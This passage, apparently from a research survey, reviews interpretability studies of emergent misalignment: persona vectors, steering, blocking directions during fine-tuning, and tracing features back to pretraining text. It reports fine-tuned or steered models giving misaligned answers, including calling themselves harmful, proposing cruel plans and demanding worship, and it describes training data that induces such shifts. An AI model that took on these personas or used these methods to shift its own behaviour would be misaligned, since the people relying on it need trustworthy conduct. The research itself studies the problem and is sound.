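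h′ = h − (h · u)u

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats steering as a test of causation. If pushing a model's activity along a representation's direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the representation influences the behaviour.

Two papers applied the method to emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features. One of these, the toxic persona feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly and helped predict which models would show it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted persona vectors for traits such as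 evil and sycophancy, and found that training data, system prompts and examples in a prompt could all shift a model along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning changes the Assistant in much the same way as a prompt does.

Steering shows that a representation can cause a behaviour, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned model, so this evidence from inside the model has the same problem as existence proofs. In the earlier example of the publisher whose model began to recommend trains, researchers might steer the original model with a Dorvik vector and see it recommend trains too, even if the railway books were the real cause of the change in the publisher's model.

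The strength of steering also matters, because experimenters can push a model's activity much further than fine-tuning would. To check for this in a different setting, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a model's activity on a correct prompt with its activity on a shuffled one, rescales the steering vector to the size of that difference, and tests whether steering still works. An equivalent check for emergent misalignment would push the model's activity along a persona vector only as far as fine-tuning on insecure code had moved it.

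### Whether the persona was there beforehand

There is strong evidence that models represent traits like evil before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors* reports extracting vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The representations may have formed even earlier, because earlier checkpoints couldn't write well enough for the method to work. Vectors from very early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (where 1 means the same direction).

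The traits developed at different rates. Evil was near its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Most of the pattern held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

Finding a vector for evil is not enough to show that the model has learned a persona. The paper acknowledges that researchers use "persona", "trait" and "character" interchangeably and that it analyzes only traits. The persona account requires the model to have learned that people who sabotage code also tend to want other bad things. A direction that makes the model more evil on every subject could come from this knowledge, but it could also be a general representation of nastiness that isn't tied to any particular character.

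### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, both blocked and activated a representation that existed in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model generated a response under a neutral prompt, then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in internal activity should reflect the change in the speaker's description.

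Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain's 5,120-dimensional space. The directions from any two domains overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. About 82% of what the domains shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style, so the method probably found more than a reckless tone.

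Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, with and without these directions, and separately added them to the original model. A judge model scored the answers.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona directions blocked throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions blocked throughout | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona directions added | Up to 45.4%, rising with strength |
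| Not fine-tuned, random vector of equal size added | None |

The random controls are valuable because any interference with a model might change its behaviour, but neither random intervention had much effect. The answers also became slightly more coherent when the persona directions were blocked, so general damage can't account for the fall to zero. The persona directions partly overlap with the direction that marks the Assistant, so blocking them might have just disrupted the Assistant. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and the rate was again 0.0%.

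This appears to meet most of the requirements, but blocking also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. Similarly, if blocking a Dorvik representation also stopped a model from learning to rhyme, the shift towards trains would disappear regardless of what had linked rhyming to trains.

This result could fit a persona theory, since giving reckless medical advice could itself require playing a reckless character. Nadaf considers that plausible, but notes that the narrow score comes from the same scale as the main result, so the collapse isn't independent evidence. The experiment also can't show whether the model lost a tendency to misbehave or lost the ability to represent bad characters at all.

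Timing also makes a large difference. When Nadaf blocked the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Either the finished model has other ways to produce harmful answers, or blocking works less well at that stage. The random directions matched the persona directions in number but may have carried much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf did not run a control that equalised this.

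### Evidence about the author

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes other behaviour. The inference account holds that the model treats the training data as evidence about their author and revises its picture of that author, which it uses on every subject. The accumulation account holds that training adjusts whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those adjustments happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf favours the inference account, which is close to persona selection.

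Comparing insecure code with the same code in an educational framing should help show whether personas explain ordinary fine-tuning effects. Nadaf calculated the first adjustment that training on each dataset would make to the model, and measured how much it would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones on unrelated questions. The increase was slightly larger for insecure code than for educational code. This difference was consistent, but it was only about 7% of the increase that both datasets shared. Ordinary, harmless chat data produced a larger increase than insecure code did.

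After training, the difference disappeared from the model's answers or even reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. So this model's behaviour did not show the contrast that best supports the persona account in Betley and colleagues' models.

Another test kept the amount of bad data fixed and varied how many domains it covered. Someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more clearly a bad adviser than someone who gives it about medicine alone, so the inference account predicts more misalignment from a mixture of domains. On Nadaf's main measure, the probability of misaligned answers, the mixture had a larger effect than four separately trained sets of weight changes added together. On a fuller measure that also counted the probability of aligned answers,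 the result had the opposite sign. When the answers were judged, 27% were misaligned for the mixture and an average of 15% for single domains, a gap that chance could explain. These results all come from one model and are weak support at best.

### From features back to pretraining text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models and traced what they found to the kind of text it might have come from. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any given moment. Each feature has a short description based on the text that activates it most.

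The team fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same domain. Comparing the two copies removes changes that any training in that domain would cause. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the identity of the Assistant. But most of the 200 features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment. The team picked about 30 per model by reading their descriptions, then steered the copies trained on good answers with each one. About a fifth of the chosen features produced emergent misalignment.

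| Model | Highest misalignment from harmful fine-tuning | Highest misalignment from steering one feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

The steering results include only settings that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The team also steered the three smaller models with 50 features picked at random from the same lists of most-changed features. These random features produced misalignment rates of 0.2% or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features, so the descriptions help identify features with the right effect.

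The feature behind the 62% responds to attempts to turn the Assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. When steered with it, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language. Other features produced different kinds of misalignment. On the same prompt, Gemma 2 demanded worship from the whole world with one feature, laid down rules about gender with another, and called for collective mobilisation with a third. If these features represent personas, fine-tuning could select any of several misaligned ones.

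The 62% figure is the best result from steering Gemma 3 with 29 features at several strengths. It measures the effect of amplifying the most effective feature, not how much the harmful training relied on it. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a feature and how well steering with it produced misalignment. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, steering the harmfully trained copies away from the features that best produced misalignment also failed to reduce it across domains.

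Steering with other features did reduce misalignment, which is closer to the evidence needed to show that personas explain ordinary fine-tuning effects. Harmful medical training had weakened a feature in Llama for describing its role as an assistant, and steering the model towards that feature cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. This doesn't establish that the weakened feature caused the misalignment, since steering any model strongly towards the role of a helpful assistant might improve its behaviour.

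### Training on the documents themselves

If a feature represents characters the model read about in pretraining, further training on texts about such characters might reactivate it and make the model misaligned. To test this, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The highest-ranked documents repeatedly involved villains, domination and coercive control, though features connected with sarcasm responded to mocking prose on almost any topic. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents show only what kind of text may have shaped the features.

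The team then chose three features and turned the top documents for each into training examples. In one version, a language model tidied the human-written text but kept its content and tone, and another model wrote a matching user request. In the other, a language model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The team also made synthetic pairs from random documents. The table compares results for two models at the same learning rate.

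| Training data | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written text linked to the feature | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the same text | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random text | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written text also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even the small effects in the top row are doubtful. The synthetic pairs caused much less incoherence. They also worked across models. At a lower learning rate, Gemma 2 reached 10.8% after training on pairs based on Gemma 3's feature, more than it reached with pairs based on its own.

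A simple version of the persona account doesn't predict this. The human-written texts contained many villains, and in a separate test with the raw documents, training moved 21 of the 23 features in the expected direction. Moving a persona feature is evidently not enough to make a model misaligned, at least when the movement is small or the model has lost the ability to give proper answers.

A defender of persona selection can point to the prediction rule, which is to consider what sort of character would say y in response to x. A journalist or a fan would write an article about a villain, so a model trained to reproduce it learns little about what a villainous assistant would say. A synthetic answer sounds like an assistant, so its malice is evidence about the Assistant's character. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the Assistant's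 role, and that synthetic data does this efficiently. They can't tell whether synthetic data is efficient because of its question-and-answer format or because a model wrote it. Training on human-written questions and answers about the same themes would separate these explanations.

Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written text produced emergent misalignment. The cases they know of used synthetic data or reinforcement learning, so the data in the insecure-code experiments may differ from most of what developers use.

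### Damage to the handling of characters

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning moves the Assistant towards a darker character and also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. They compared three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models: the original, one trained on insecure code, and one trained on secure code. Each version answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. It answered each item ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

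After fine-tuning on insecure code, the answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its original answers, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Repeated answers from the same character also agreed less. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of that loss comes with fine-tuning on either kind of code. The two differ more clearly in the size of the disagreements. GPT-4o's ten answers differed by four points or more for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none originally.

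A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same kind of one-number answer.

Costa and Vicente also looked for a familiar villainous persona in models trained on insecure code and didn't find one. When an original model played a toxic character, it gave low ratings to caring for others and to fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly rated every moral value highly. They don't look like they have adopted the toxic character, though a model playing a villain could presumably lie on a questionnaire.

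The internal evidence comes from one of the Qwen models, which the researchers gave 1,000 different characters to play. They measured the effective number of dimensions along which the model's activity differed between characters. At the final layer, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only about half a point. Shifting every character by the same amount in the same direction wouldn't change this measure, so a uniform move towards evil can't explain the drop. But the effect is small outside the last layers and comes from a single training run of each kind.

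If Costa and Vicente are right, fine-tuning on insecure code both selects a character and damages the model's ability to play characters. They point out that a toxic persona feature could reflect either the selection or the damage. A model that can no longer distinguish "assistant" from "harmful" might activate that feature as much as one that has selected a villain. To test whether selection requires damage, they propose adding a second training goal that preserves the model's answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still turned malicious, selection would be possible without damage.

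### Closeness and disbelief

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) poses a more direct challenge, reporting that the original model's internal activity can be used to predict where a fine-tuned model will behave badly. Test questions that lay closer to the centre of the training data in that activity got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is roughly what latent-state matching predicts. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, prompting a model to play an evil persona gave a different relationship between distance and behaviour.

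The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona, and that no general direction for misalignment carries over between fine-tuned models. This is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random controls). The two studies differ in models, data and methods, and nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same models.

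A correlation with distance from the training data is also compatible with a persona explanation. The Assistant might adopt a malicious persona mainly in conversations that resemble the training data, in which case distance would predict when the persona appears. Anyone who gives this explanation should also predict that the persona's traits appear together, so that questions which bring out contempt for humans also bring out a willingness to deceive them.

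Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training data can cause misalignment without any harmful content. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems and other harmless questions. When the mathematics answers were mildly wrong, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% when they were most absurdly wrong. In a second experiment, they trained the model on one of 12 false facts at a time. The model was generally more misaligned when its internal activity still favoured the true fact more strongly after training. The correlation was 0.96 excluding the one exception, a fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the pattern predicts.

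On the persona account, a natural explanation is that someone who confidently states what they don't believe is a liar. As that would predict, scores on the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose with the wrongness of the answers. The team also generated two sets of answers asserting each false fact, one by instructing the model to assert it and the other by describing a world in which it was true. Training on the instructed answers caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, which again fits the idea of a liar. But the two sets looked alike when the team measured them with eight persona vectors. The vectors could be used to detect that the data was false, but not to predict which version would cause more misalignment. The persona account therefore seems to fit the behaviour here better than it fits the measurements designed to track personas.

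### What the tools can see

Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence, including the evidence for their own account, may be biased. Representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns from scratch during post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find reused ones, whether or not most representations are reused.

The methods above could have missed causes unrelated to personas. Vetter and colleagues used a fixed set of features, so, as they acknowledge, they could see existing features strengthen or weaken but not new ones form. They then chose features whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks and manipulation. Nadaf extracted directions by contrasting reckless and cautious speakers, which was unlikely to reveal a mechanism unconnected with speakers. Interventions and random controls help show that what the researchers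 found matters, but they don't test for causes that the search could not have found.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all side effects come from reused personas and half from something new, and that researchers identify the mechanism in 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. They would then have traced 40% of all side effects to reused personas and 5% to something new. Personas would account for eight out of nine mechanisms in the published literature but only half of the effects.

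### Why this gives no share

Among these side effects of fine-tuning, only emergent misalignment has causal evidence about its mechanism. In models fine-tuned on harmful code or advice, researchers have identified representations that exist before the fine-tuning and change with it. Manipulating these representations can increase or reduce the misalignment. It remains unclear whether they are characters or something more general, or how much they contribute compared with damage to the model or closeness to the training data. For fine-tuning on harmless but false answers, the evidence from persona vectors is only correlational. None of the interventions covered the bird names or the loss of safety behaviour after benign fine-tuning.

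Nadaf's results show that interventions can't establish what share of a fine-tuning effect comes from personas. Blocking the same directions removed all the misalignment when done during training and about a third when done afterwards. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning produced more misalignment than the fine-tuning had. The percentages for different causes also don't have to add up to 100. If a side effect requires both a malicious persona and a weakened tendency to refuse, blocking either one removes the whole effect.

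Estimating the share of side effects that personas explain also requires a representative sample, but researchers study emergent misalignment because it is alarming and surprising. It may not even be common, as Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report that it largely fails to reproduce across openly available models. Researchers would have to randomly sample developers' fine-tuning runs, record every unintended change in behaviour, including the dull ones, and test each for a persona with tools that could also detect other causes.
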